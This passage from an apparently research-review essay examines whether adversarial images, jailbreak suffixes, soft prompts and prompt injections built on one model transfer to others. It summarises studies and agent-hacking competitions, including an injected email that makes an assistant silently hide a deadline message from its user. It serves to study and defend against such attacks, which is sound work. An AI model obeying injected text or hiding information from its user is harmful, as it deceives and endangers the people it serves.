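A more serious gap is that Zhang and colleagues had no photographs altered towards an unrelated phrase for comparison. The altered pictures carry visible noise, and in another experiment, models shown an original and its altered copy correctly identified the altered one by its noise. A model that calls a noisy photograph fake may therefore have detected the tampering instead of misreading the picture. In the moon-landing example, ChatGPT answered that the image looked altered or synthetic, which was true. This answer still misleads someone who wants to know whether the landing happened, but it is poor evidence that the model's embedding moved towards "fake news".

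The results with faces are harder to attribute to noise alone. Noise might stop a model from recognising Jackie Chan, but there is no reason it would make the model name Taylor Swift. The targeted rates of 22% to 54% are therefore good evidence of transfer, even without a control. The untargeted rates of 84% to 96% are weaker evidence, because they count every failure to name the real person, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the models failed on the unaltered photographs.

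Zhang and colleagues did run controls in some smaller demonstrations. Every model recommended a $440 watch over a $50 one, but switched to the $50 watch after its picture was altered to match a Rolex. Google's reverse image search correctly identified an unaltered photograph of Donald Trump, but returned results about Elon Musk when the photograph was altered to match Musk. These are single examples, but the alteration clearly caused the change.

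Success rose steeply with the budget, as it does in transfer between classifiers. At 4/255, the targeted attack on faces almost never worked on any of the four models, and at 16/255 it worked much more often than at 8/255. Running the attack for longer helped up to about 10,000 steps. After that, success against Gemini 3.1 Pro fell slightly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to too much optimisation against CLIP in particular, which is similar to the overfitting to a surrogate described earlier.

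### Where the attack fails

Zhang and colleagues picked their source and target pictures by hand because some pairs work much better than others. They argue that a real attacker would do the same and could privately test several versions before posting one. That is reasonable, but the rates then apply to favourable pictures, not to photographs chosen at random. This affects the face test less, since it covers every pairing of the ten people.

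Legible text in the picture is a bigger obstacle. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model, apparently because the models read the article. Altering the whole screenshot, including the text, worked on some models. One such screenshot named the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki and reported his death, yet five of the six models identified him as Elon Musk every time. Altering the whole screenshot still failed if the user asked what the article said about the person. Pictures of medicine boxes, which are mostly text, needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual one.

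At 8/255, some of the alterations are barely noticeable and others are fairly obvious, especially in high-resolution pictures. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these visible traces are part of why the attack transfers. When they altered random noise to match the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking", the result contained a recognisable figure with a cigarette and fragments of the words. If the attack adds a faint picture of the target, it should work on any model whose image encoder represents pictures roughly as CLIP does. It would then resemble the attacks built on hardened classifiers, which also depend on visible features.

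### Whether the question protects the model

A user's question can contain information that contradicts the altered picture, as the news screenshots suggest. Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) tested this on three open vision-language models in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*. They used white-box attacks on each model's own image encoder and did not attack the language model.

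Cui and colleagues found that attacking the pictures made models' captions much less accurate. They asked each model for a caption and tested whether it retrieved the right photograph's captions from among all those in the collection. A PGD attack at 8/255 reduced the success rate from 37.8% to 1.9% for InstructBLIP and from 36.6% to 13.1% for LLaVA. The language model added little protection when the picture was its only source of information.

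The models did much better when they had to answer a specific question. On a standard set of questions about photographs, InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 56.3%, and LLaVA's from 78.4% to 64.4%. Cui and colleagues found that accuracy fell most on questions about the attacked object, such as its colour. A model that no longer recognised an aeroplane could often still tell whether the photograph was taken at sunset. On science questions, the attack lowered LLaVA's accuracy by only about three percentage points, but a model can answer many of those questions from the text alone.

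To test the effect of context directly, Cui and colleagues asked the models to name the main object in a picture, then asked again with a one-sentence description of the correct object added.

| Model | Unaltered picture | Attacked picture | Attacked picture with description |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 87.5% | 48.3% | 73.6% |
| BLIP2 | 86.5% | 28.6% | 87.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 89.9% | 21.1% | 66.9% |

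This apparent protection may come from the description itself, which nearly gives away the answer. Under a stronger attack with a much larger budget, BLIP2's accuracy with the description rose to 98.4%, slightly above its score on unaltered pictures with the description. Cui and colleagues suggest that the model was ignoring the altered picture and repeating the description.

A fairer version doesn't reveal which object is correct. Cui and colleagues described 20 candidate objects to LLaVA one at a time, asked whether each was present, and took the most confident answer. Accuracy on attacked pictures was 65.3%, compared with 48.3% for the plain question. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also rose, from 87.5% to 98.4%, so the attack still removed about a third of the correct answers, down from 45% with the plain question. Context that doesn't contain the answer therefore helps only moderately.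 The attacks also weren't tailored to the question, and an attacker who expected this kind of questioning might do better.

The encoder is still the weak point in newer models of this type. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that models built on the original CLIP are severely vulnerable to perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel, and that adversarially training the encoder on images and text together made more difference than scale alone.

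### Broad surrogates and narrow ones

CLIP is less capable than GPT-5.4, but it isn't narrow. It was trained on pictures from all over the web, about two billion of them for some public versions. Zhang and colleagues therefore showed that a less capable model can be used to fool a more capable one. This doesn't refute the first of the three claims, which is that a narrow model can't be used to fool a general one.

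Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, come closer to testing this because they used both kinds of surrogate. They built targeted attacks on up to 64 classifiers at once, most of them trained only on ImageNet, to make a picture pass for a cat, car, ship, deer or bird with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They then tested the altered images on three open vision-language models, LLaVA, DeepSeek-VL and Phi-3-vision.

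With only a few classifiers as surrogates, the attacks rarely worked on any of the three vision-language models. The attacks succeeded more often as Liu and colleagues added classifiers, but the vision-language models remained harder to fool than ordinary image classifiers for every kind of target object. Liu and colleagues attribute this to training on both pictures and text. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the smallest of the three, Phi-3-vision, was the most robust.

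They then switched to 12 CLIP-type encoders and tried larger models. The table gives the share of pictures for which the model's description mentioned the attacker's chosen object, averaged here over the five objects.

| Target model | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL Plus | 58% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 44% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 73% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 38% | 79% |
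| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% | 78% |

At the larger budget, Liu and colleagues' attacks on GPT-4o succeeded more than 90% of the time for cats, ships and birds, but only 52% of the time for cars, so the rate above 90% that they advertise doesn't hold for every category. That budget also leaves more visible noise, and the successes include pictures that the model described as noisy or distorted. Still, these were targeted attacks on models that the attackers could not inspect, and larger models were not consistently harder to fool. Llama 3.2, with 90 billion weights, was only slightly harder to fool than DeepSeek-VL, with seven billion.

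The two experiments suggest that broad surrogates work much better than narrow ones against general models. They aren't a controlled comparison, since the number of surrogates differs and DeepSeek-VL is the only target in both. Part of CLIP's advantage may also come from its similarity to the targets' own encoders. LLaVA, for example, uses a CLIP encoder, so an attack built on CLIP is close to a direct attack on part of LLaVA. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose enough about their encoders to show how far this applies to GPT-4o or Claude.

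A surrogate can be smaller than the biggest CLIP models. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) built its attacks using only ALBEF, a small vision-language model from 2021, and reported success rates of 67.7% against Claude 3.5 and 67.5% against GPT-4o. However, the standard for success was low. The target model's caption only had to match the picture less well than a reference level, and didn't have to describe anything the attacker had chosen.

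### Adding more surrogates

Liu and colleagues found that success grows with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, T:

success rate = α log T + C.

Each doubling of T therefore adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If one surrogate gives 10% and each doubling adds 8 points, two surrogates give 18%, four give 26%, and 64 give 58%. The slope α depends on the target model, and the starting level C depends on details of the attack. The rule must stop holding as success approaches 100%, and with few surrogates the result depends heavily on which ones the attacker chooses.

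Extra surrogates reduce overfitting, much as extra training data does, because the attack can't rely on the quirks of any one model. Liu and colleagues prove that, if the surrogates are a random sample from a population of models, the gap between the attack's loss and the best achievable loss on the whole population shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of surrogates. They acknowledge that public classifiers trained on the same ImageNet pictures are not a random sample, so the proof is only a rough guide to the measurements.

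Simply averaging the surrogates' gradients doesn't work well. The gradients of many ordinary classifiers point in such different directions that they largely cancel out, and the attack stalls. Liu and colleagues instead used a method that favours changes on which the surrogates agree. The larger set of ordinary classifiers then raised success against adversarially trained classifiers by more than 20 percentage points, and against the purifier DiffPure by more than 30. So even if attacks built on a single surrogate rarely transfer, an attacker with a large collection of free models may succeed far more often.

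More recent attacks use deliberately varied surrogates. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) combines CLIP with encoders trained only on images and with open vision-language models. Its attack also covers parts of the image and has an open model describe the rest, to find the areas that most affect the description. It then allocates more of its budget to those areas.

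Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report success rates of up to 93% across GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without querying the target model while building the attack. Querying the target to find its sensitive areas raised the maximum to 97%. Both figures are best results, not averages, and none of the three was its developer's strongest model when the study appeared in October 2026. The typical change to a pixel was no more than about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, so unusually heavy distortion doesn't seem to explain the attack's success. The attack relies on broadly trained surrogates, so the results provide little evidence about narrow ones.

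### Simple classifiers against language models

The narrowest surrogates come from a study of network security, *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026). Li tested language models that read a written summary of a network connection, with details such as its duration and the number of bytes sent, and decide whether the connection is normal or part of an attack. The models had between 3.8 and 32 billion weights, and Li had trained some of them further on this task.

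The main surrogate was a set of boosted decision trees, a standard method for tabular data that adds up the outputs of many small trees. Li changed only values that the sender of the traffic controls, each by at most a fixed share of its range, and then wrote the altered values into the summary. As a check, Li repeated the attack with two other surrogates on eight pairings of a language model and a dataset. Attacks built on the decision trees succeeded 50.1% of the time, those built on a small neural network 49.6%, and those built on logistic regression 50.5%. Logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum of the inputs, is about as narrow and simple as a surrogate can be.

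A control experiment weakens this evidence against the claim that narrow attacks fail on general models. Li compared the attack built on decision trees with random changes of the same size to the same values. On one dataset, the attack fooled the language model Llama 3 8B 60.7% of the time and the random changes fooled it 45.2% of the time, about three quarters as often. On a second dataset, the rates were 12.6% and 8.9%. When Li wrote the same numbers in JSON, a common data format, random changes worked at least as well as the attack.

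The surrogate did help somewhat in the original format, where the attack beat random changes in all six comparisons. But much of the damage seems to come from the language model's poor natural robustness, since it often failed when many numbers were changed at random. That would also explain why three very different surrogates gave nearly the same success rate. Li also tried changing one value at a time, which hardly ever fooled the language models on the dataset where random changes worked well.

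Some of the altered summaries describe impossible traffic. For example, Li's method can produce a fractional number of packets. On one dataset, rounding such values to whole numbers made no difference at the smallest budget but reduced success by 22% to 26% at the larger ones. The method also doesn't check whether the altered traffic would still carry out its attack.

Li also tested the attacks built on decision trees on two narrow models. Against a different set of boosted trees, the attacks worked less often than against the language models on two datasets, about equally often on two, and more often on one. Against a small neural network, they worked only 1% to 22% of the time, far less often than against the language models on every dataset. Yet the small network agreed with the surrogate on 72% to 88% of unaltered connections, while the language models agreed on only 25% to 68%, so transfer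 did not depend only on how similar the models were.

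## Do attacks that change a model's behaviour carry over from weaker to stronger models?

Jailbreaks and prompt injections have to change what a model does, against its training or its user's wishes, whereas an altered photograph that makes a model mistake Jackie Chan for Taylor Swift changes only what the model perceives. Prompt injections often target agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as email or a command line.

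Attacks on behaviour may transfer less well than attacks on image encoders. Image encoders learn from broadly similar web pictures, but each company teaches its models to refuse harmful requests with its own methods and examples. An attack that gets past one model's refusals may depend on details that other models don't share.

### Jailbreaks built into pictures

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues searched for pictures that would make vision-language models comply with harmful requests. They adjusted a picture's pixels until a surrogate model was likely to give harmful answers to a set of requests. Then they gave the picture and new requests to other models, and had Claude 3 Opus score how harmful and useful the answers were.

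Schaeffer and colleagues tested more than 40 open models. Most came from Prismatic, a suite that joins a few image encoders and language models in many combinations, which let them vary one component at a time.

Adversarial images made to attack a single vision-language model always worked on that model, and took fewer than 500 steps to make whether or not its language model had received safety training. But across 30 models attacked one at a time, no image worked on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model.

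Using more surrogates didn't help either. Schaeffer and colleagues built pictures to attack three groups of eight models, and each picture jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that each doubling of the number of surrogates made models more likely to misread a picture.

The researchers found transfer only to near-copies of the surrogate, the model used to build the attack. In one test, four models started from identical weights and differed only in how much extra data they were trained on. A picture built to attack one of them raised the others' harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the surrogate. In another test, the researchers built a picture to attack a model after one pass through its training data, then tried it on the same model after three passes. The model scored about 40%, not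 far above its score of about 30% without an attack, so the further training had undone most of the attack's effect.

Attacks made against eight near-copies at once transferred strongly to a ninth. However, no attack transferred to a model that had the same parts but was trained in two stages instead of one.

We can learn little about generality from these failures, because the surrogates and targets had similar sizes and did the same job. A picture that fails on a later version of the same model fails because the attack fits its surrogate very closely, not because the later version is broader.

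Schaeffer and colleagues failed to find transferable image jailbreaks, but they are careful not to claim that none exist. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) has since reported some that do transfer, and attributes the earlier failures to overfitting to the surrogate model.

### Inputs and internal representations

Adversarial images transfer between image classifiers but not, as jailbreaks, between vision-language models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that transfer depends on whether an attack changes a model's input or its internal representations. Models trained on similar data learn to give similar outputs for the same input, so an attack on the input can work on several of them. But they may represent information differently, so a change to one model's internal representations would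 have a different effect in another model.

They prove this for a simple case. Let φ(x) be a network's internal representation of an input x, a list of H numbers, and let w be the weights that turn this list into an output:

f(x) = w · φ(x).

A second network holds the same information in a different arrangement, Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is a matrix that can reorder or mix the numbers. Its weights are rearranged to match, as Qᵀw. The two rearrangements cancel out, so the networks give identical outputs for every input, and any altered input that fools the first also fools the second.

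If the attacker instead adds δ to the representation, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), which is usually a different amount.

For example, two networks might each represent an animal with two numbers, its furriness and its size. Both networks base their output on furriness alone, but the first stores furriness first and the second stores size first. Adding 5 to the first number raises the first network's output by 5. In the second network, the same change affects only size, so the output stays the same.

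A chance match becomes unlikely as representations get longer. If Q is a random rotation, the change is equally likely to move the second network's output the right way or the wrong way. Ignoring direction, its average effect is about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the first network, where H is the length of the representation. For a representation of 4,096 numbers, this is 1.2%.

In many vision-language models, the language model originally learned from text, and a small network called a projector converts the image encoder's output into the kind of internal numbers that the language model uses for words. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat text as the language model's real input and compare a picture to an implant that stimulates a brain directly.

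They tested the idea on three kinds of model.

The experiment with image classifiers used ten networks of the same design that differed only in their random starting points. Attacks on the pixels worked about as well on the other networks as on the surrogates (the networks used to develop the attacks), or slightly less well. Attacks on the numbers inside a layer worked on the surrogates but seldom on the others, except sometimes at the first layer, where the networks had presumably diverged least.

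In language models' prompts, Gupta and colleagues replaced words with a "soft prompt", a sequence of 80 embeddings that the attacker can adjust freely and that need not correspond to any text. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model hardly ever worked on an independently developed one. They did transfer among 13 versions of a single Llama model that the researchers had trained further on different data. These versions' internal representations were closely aligned, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

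With vision-language models, the researchers reversed the experiment and looked for attacks that would transfer. They built text jailbreaks using two of 16 Prismatic models at a time as surrogates. Success on the other 14 ranged from 0% to 100%, and was generally higher for models that shared a language model with the surrogates. Attacks made directly on the projector's output, bypassing both the image encoder and the projector, also transferred. This suggests that the projector is the main barrier to transfer, because each model's projector represents images differently.

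The classifier test was easy because the ten networks were so alike. A weakness of the language-model test is that, by a second measure of similarity, some pairs of independent models were as closely aligned as the versions of Llama, even though soft prompts generally didn't transfer between independent models. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure has been proven to predict transfer, and that their soft prompts gave unstable results between runs.

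The distinction itself is also a problem, because pixels are an input to the vision-language model as a whole, and the altered photographs of Zhang and colleagues did fool such models. One plausible explanation for the two results is that every projector has to pass on what a picture shows, or the model would be useless. An attack that turns one face into another in the encoder's embedding uses this information, while a jailbreak picture relies on side effects of one particular projector, which developers have no reason to reproduce. Gupta and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

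Gupta and colleagues cite research suggesting that the internal representations of different models grow more alike as the models get larger. If this is right, attacks on representations would transfer more often between large models than between small ones, and more general models may offer less protection in future.

### Jailbreaks written in text

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) made the best-known claim that jailbreaks transfer, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used an automated search to find suffixes, short strings of mostly meaningless text, that made small open models comply with harmful requests. These models were versions of Vicuna and Guanaco with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The researchers then added the same suffixes to 388 other harmful requests and sent them to much stronger commercial models.

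| Target | No suffix | Best single suffix | At least one of four suffixes worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The middle column leaves out one long suffix, made by joining three others, that reached 79.6% on GPT-3.5 by itself. Zou and colleagues counted an attack on PaLM-2 as a success if any of eight answers to the request was harmful, which raises the rates for that model.

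These attacks do transfer from weaker to stronger models, but very unevenly. Adversarial suffixes that worked on nearly half of the requests to Claude 1 almost never worked on Claude 2. As with adversarial images, searching longer for suffixes eventually made them transfer less well.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment on 13 open models. They built three suffixes for each set of surrogates and counted how many more requests each target complied with when the suffix was present. They judged success with a model trained to recognise harmful content, whereas the earlier test looked for particular phrases in the answer.

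The suffixes transferred inconsistently, and to some models not at all. On average, they did not raise the success rate against Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B or one version of Starling 7B. Suffixes did not transfer between the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 in either direction. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They relied less on these two results because OpenAI may have patched its models against known suffixes.

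Developers had trained all the resistant models on preferences, adjusting each model according to which of two answers people or another model rated higher. The more vulnerable models had mostly learned by imitating examples of good answers. One of these was Vicuna, whose examples came from a larger aligned model. That may have made Vicuna an unusually good surrogate for some commercial models. If so, the 2023 results overstate how well an arbitrary small model would work as a surrogate.

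Meade and colleagues also compared models with the same size and initial training. They took the basic version of Llama 2 7B, before any safety training, and taught it to refuse by imitation in three ways. The resulting models seemed safe on ordinary harmful requests, giving harmful answers between 0.2% and 4.8% of the time, compared with 0% for the official chat version. But suffixes jailbroke all three faster and more often than they did the official version. Since the models were also almost equally broad, the difference must come mainly from how they learned to refuse.

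Failures to transfer aren't always due to the surrogate model. Suffixes that Meade and colleagues built directly on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points. They used a single search method, stopped each search after 24 hours, and don't rule out transferable suffixes for such models. Zou and colleagues had reported 84% success with a suffix built directly on the smaller Llama 2, so the strictness of the test and the details of the search matter a great deal.

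### Whether size or safety training blocks the attack

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied what distinguishes suffixes that transfer between models from those that don't. They built 10,000 suffixes on each of four models and measured how each suffix changed the model's internal state.

Ball and colleagues' main measurement uses what earlier researchers called the refusal direction, which is the average of a model's internal activations over many harmful requests minus the average over many harmless ones. Moving the activations along this direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, and moving them the other way makes it refuse less. They found that suffixes were more likely to transfer if they pushed the model strongly away from refusal, and that requests were easier to jailbreak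 if they activated the refusal direction only weakly before a suffix was added. Similarity in meaning between two requests had little effect on whether a suffix transferred between them.

They also found that suffixes built on Llama 3.2, which has one billion weights, worked better on Qwen 2.5, which has three billion, than the other way round. Llama 3.2 was harder to jailbreak despite being smaller, so in this pair attacks transferred better from the more resistant model to the less resistant one.

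A model's size may still affect whether an attack carries over when safety training plays no part. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) built suffixes that make a model answer in German. A suffix that worked on 90% of the prompts for Gemma-2-2B worked on 65% for an older Gemma of the same size but only 5% for Gemma-2-9B. One built on Qwen3-1.7B worked on 95% of the prompts for that model and for a slightly smaller relative, and on 60% for Qwen3-4B. Developers don't train models to refuse to speak German, so something other than refusal must make these suffixes less effective on the larger models. But the evidence comes from only two pairs of smaller and larger models, with 20 prompts each, so the 5% figure represents a single prompt.

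### Prompt injections against agents

Automated suffixes don't cover the attacks that people can write using their understanding of a situation. The largest body of evidence on how these human-written attacks transfer comes from public competitions in which people attack agents for prize money.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that the company Gray Swan AI ran with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. In 18 of the competition's 41 scenarios, the agent used tools such as email or a shop's ordering system. In 15 it worked on software, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks.

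Each scenario gave the attacker control of one piece of text that the agent would read. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker writes the body of a marketing email in the same inbox. The attacker wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the agent's reply.

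The competition drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. At least one attempt succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main competition, and against Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and ran each one on every model that could handle the scenario. They call the model on which an attack first succeeded its source. The table shows how attacks from some of the sources performed on other models.

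| Source of the attacks | Number of attacks | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44% to 81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 in all | 1% to 5% on Opus 4.5, above 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks carried over from Opus 4.5 to Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, far more often than in the other direction. Of the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, at least 44% (about 20) also beat Qwen3 VL, and the true number may be as high as 35. Of the 276 attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, 0% also beat Opus 4.5. That percentage is rounded, so at most one attack succeeded. Someone who could practise only on Qwen3 VL would therefore have found almost no attacks that worked on Opus 4.5.

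Qwen3 VL isn't an exception. About 67 of all the attacks, or 2.5%, worked on Opus 4.5. People had originally found at least 22 of these on Opus 4.5 itself and at least 18 on Sonnet 4.5. Attacks from the other eleven models therefore succeeded at most about 1% of the time.

### What makes transfer run downhill

"Stronger" in these results means harder to attack, not more general or more capable. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of graduate-level science questions, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all 13 models, the link between science scores and robustness was weak and could easily be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training affect its robustness more than its raw capability does. Attacks transfer badly from less robust to more robust models, but this isn't evidence of a barrier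 between narrow and general ones.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which get past strong safety training exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, whereas attacks on vulnerable models often use simpler tricks. They may be right, but much of the pattern would appear even if attacks differed only in strength. Suppose a model is beaten by any attack stronger than its own threshold, and attackers make the same attempts on two models, succeeding 8.5% of the time on one and 0.5% on the other. Every attack that beats the robust model would then beat the vulnerable one too, but only about 6% of the attacks that beat the vulnerable model (0.5 out of every 8.5) would beat the robust one. The refusal measurements of Ball and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, since suffixes that push harder against refusal transfer better.

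The measured rates differ from this for both downward and upward transfer. Downward transfer was well below 100%, partly because the same attack doesn't always work twice. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once per model, and some failed even on the model they had originally worked on. Upward transfer to Opus 4.5 was below 6%.

Some of the gap between upward and downward transfer probably reflects which scenarios the attacks came from. The 44 attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 come from only about a third of the scenarios, and these may be easier for an attacker, since even a very robust model could be beaten in them. Attacks that succeeded against vulnerable models come from nearly every scenario, including many in which no attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded. Comparing transfer within each scenario would show how much of the gap this explains.

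The participants' behaviour could have pushed the measured transfer in the opposite direction. They chose which models and scenarios to attack, and when an attack worked on one model they could adapt it for others, so the collection contains attacks that people had already reused. One family of 63 almost identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results reflect the habits of a fairly small group. Participants saw the models under random names, which kept them from favouring a particular company's models.

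Most of the models ran with their reasoning switched off, to put them on an equal footing with models that can't reason before answering. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kimi K2 is the only model that Dziemian and colleagues tested both ways on the collected attacks, and 30% of them succeeded with reasoning on and 35% with it off. The researchers also asked companies to turn off the separate filters that many services use to catch attacks. Attackers could see the whole conversation leading up to their text, which a real attacker usually can't.

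Gray Swan publicly released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed commercial models. Because of this selection, anyone who checks the results by testing these attacks on commercial models will find little transfer.

### An earlier competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a larger, earlier contest, which Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran in the spring of 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and over 60,000 of the attempts succeeded. Unlike in the later contest, participants could also attack by chatting with the agent directly, and the tasks included getting it to produce prohibited content.

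Attacks that had beaten the more robust models tended to work on the less robust ones, and attacks from almost any source worked on vulnerable models. Models from the same company also tended to share weaknesses. Attacks found on OpenAI's o3 transferred particularly well, but o3 was added to the contest late, when participants already knew what worked on other models, so some of the attacks credited to it may have been reused.

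The same company ran both contests on the same platform, so they are not fully independent evidence. But they covered different generations of models, and both times the organisers found that capability and robustness were weakly related.

The earlier contest also shows why a low transfer rate for a single attack may give little protection. Its organisers collected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. One attack per scenario beat a model in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, the figure approached 100% for most models. An attacker with many old attacks doesn't need to know which will transfer, as long as the target allows repeated attempts.

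## Are larger and more broadly trained image models harder to attack directly?

A new model can withstand every attack that people built on older models and still fail when an attacker works on it directly. For images, the most encouraging evidence that size helps comes from Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 models, which had between 20 million and 2.9 billion weights and had learned from between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered pictures in six ways and recorded each model's attack success rate, which here means the share of correctly classified pictures that the model got wrong after the alteration. Averaged over the six kinds of attack, the results fit a simple line:

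attack success rate (in %) = −13.39 · log₁₀(number of weights) + 141.18.

This gives 41% for a model with 30 million weights, 28% for 300 million and 14% for 3 billion, so the rate falls by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. The line would reach zero at about 35 billion weights, so it can't hold for much larger models.

The amount of training data mattered much less than model size. Taken alone, ten times as many training images lowered the success rate by 3.2 points. But the larger models had usually been trained on more images too. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, ten times the weights lowered the rate by 12.5 points, and ten times the images lowered it by only 0.5. The number of images is a rough measure of breadth, though. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and models trained on about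 155 times as many came close to its robustness but did not match it.

### Disturbances that nobody optimised

What these results mean for an attacker depends on the six kinds of attack tested. One randomly shifted a picture's hue, saturation, contrast or brightness. Two laid patterns of shapes over the picture, like those in some online tests used to distinguish people from bots. A fourth manipulated pictures using objects from COCO, a separate image collection. The fifth used the snow, blur and noise from Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, and the sixth used artistic renditions of familiar objects.

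None of these attacks uses the model's gradient or searches for a change that defeats one particular model, so by the definitions used so far, the fit describes natural robustness, despite the study's title. Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only black-box attacks, and they leave to future work whether the trend holds for gradient-based ones.

Even for these disturbances, training on the right pictures could make up for a lack of size. Zimmerli and colleagues took ResNet-50, one of the smallest networks in the study, and trained it further on a mixture of ordinary pictures and pictures covered by faint masks. They compared several models with six people on an easy ten-category task. The retrained ResNet-50 was one of the two models that came closest to the people, while the original ResNet-50 did badly even with the faintest mask. The retrained network also coped with masks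 of new shapes and sizes, but not with masks in colours it hadn't seen.

### CLIP on unusual pictures and under attack

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, is a good test of what broad training adds. It handles unusual pictures better than older classifiers. In Zimmerli and colleagues' tests, snow, blur and similar corruptions made ResNet-50 misclassify 39.3% of the pictures it had classified correctly without them, compared with 24.8% for one of OpenAI's larger CLIP models.

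However, that CLIP model is also about 17 times the size of ResNet-50. The fitted line predicts a difference of 16 points from size alone, slightly more than the 14.5 points observed. The comparison is approximate because the line averages over all six kinds of attack, but it shows little sign of an extra benefit from broader training. Most CLIP models did worse than the size of their training sets would suggest, perhaps because captioned web pictures vary in quality.

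An older result looks more impressive, partly because of how the test images were chosen. *ImageNet-A* is a collection of real, unaltered photographs that its makers chose because a classifier trained on ImageNet got them wrong. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) reports that an ImageNet-trained network classified 10.2% of them correctly, while the largest of a group of networks that Facebook had trained on roughly a billion Instagram pictures reached 61.0%. Choosing photographs this way puts other ImageNet classifiers at a disadvantage, so the test resembles taking a fixed set of attacks built against a narrow model and trying them on a broader one.

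There is no comparable sign of progress against optimised perturbations. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, note that networks from small early ones to modern ones such as CLIP are vulnerable, and that methods which handle unusual inputs very well remain extremely brittle under targeted attack. Cui and colleagues' white-box attacks on LLaVA's CLIP encoder support this.

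Researchers can make CLIP considerably harder to attack by training its encoder further on adversarial examples. *TeCoA*, an early method, does this with labelled pictures. It looks for altered images that CLIP matches to the wrong description and trains the encoder to match them to the right one. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), a later method called FARE avoids some of TeCoA's overfitting by using no labels or text at all. It starts with a copy of the original encoder and adjusts the copy's weights to

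minimise, over the new encoder, the maximum of ‖f_new(x′) − f_old(x)‖², subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

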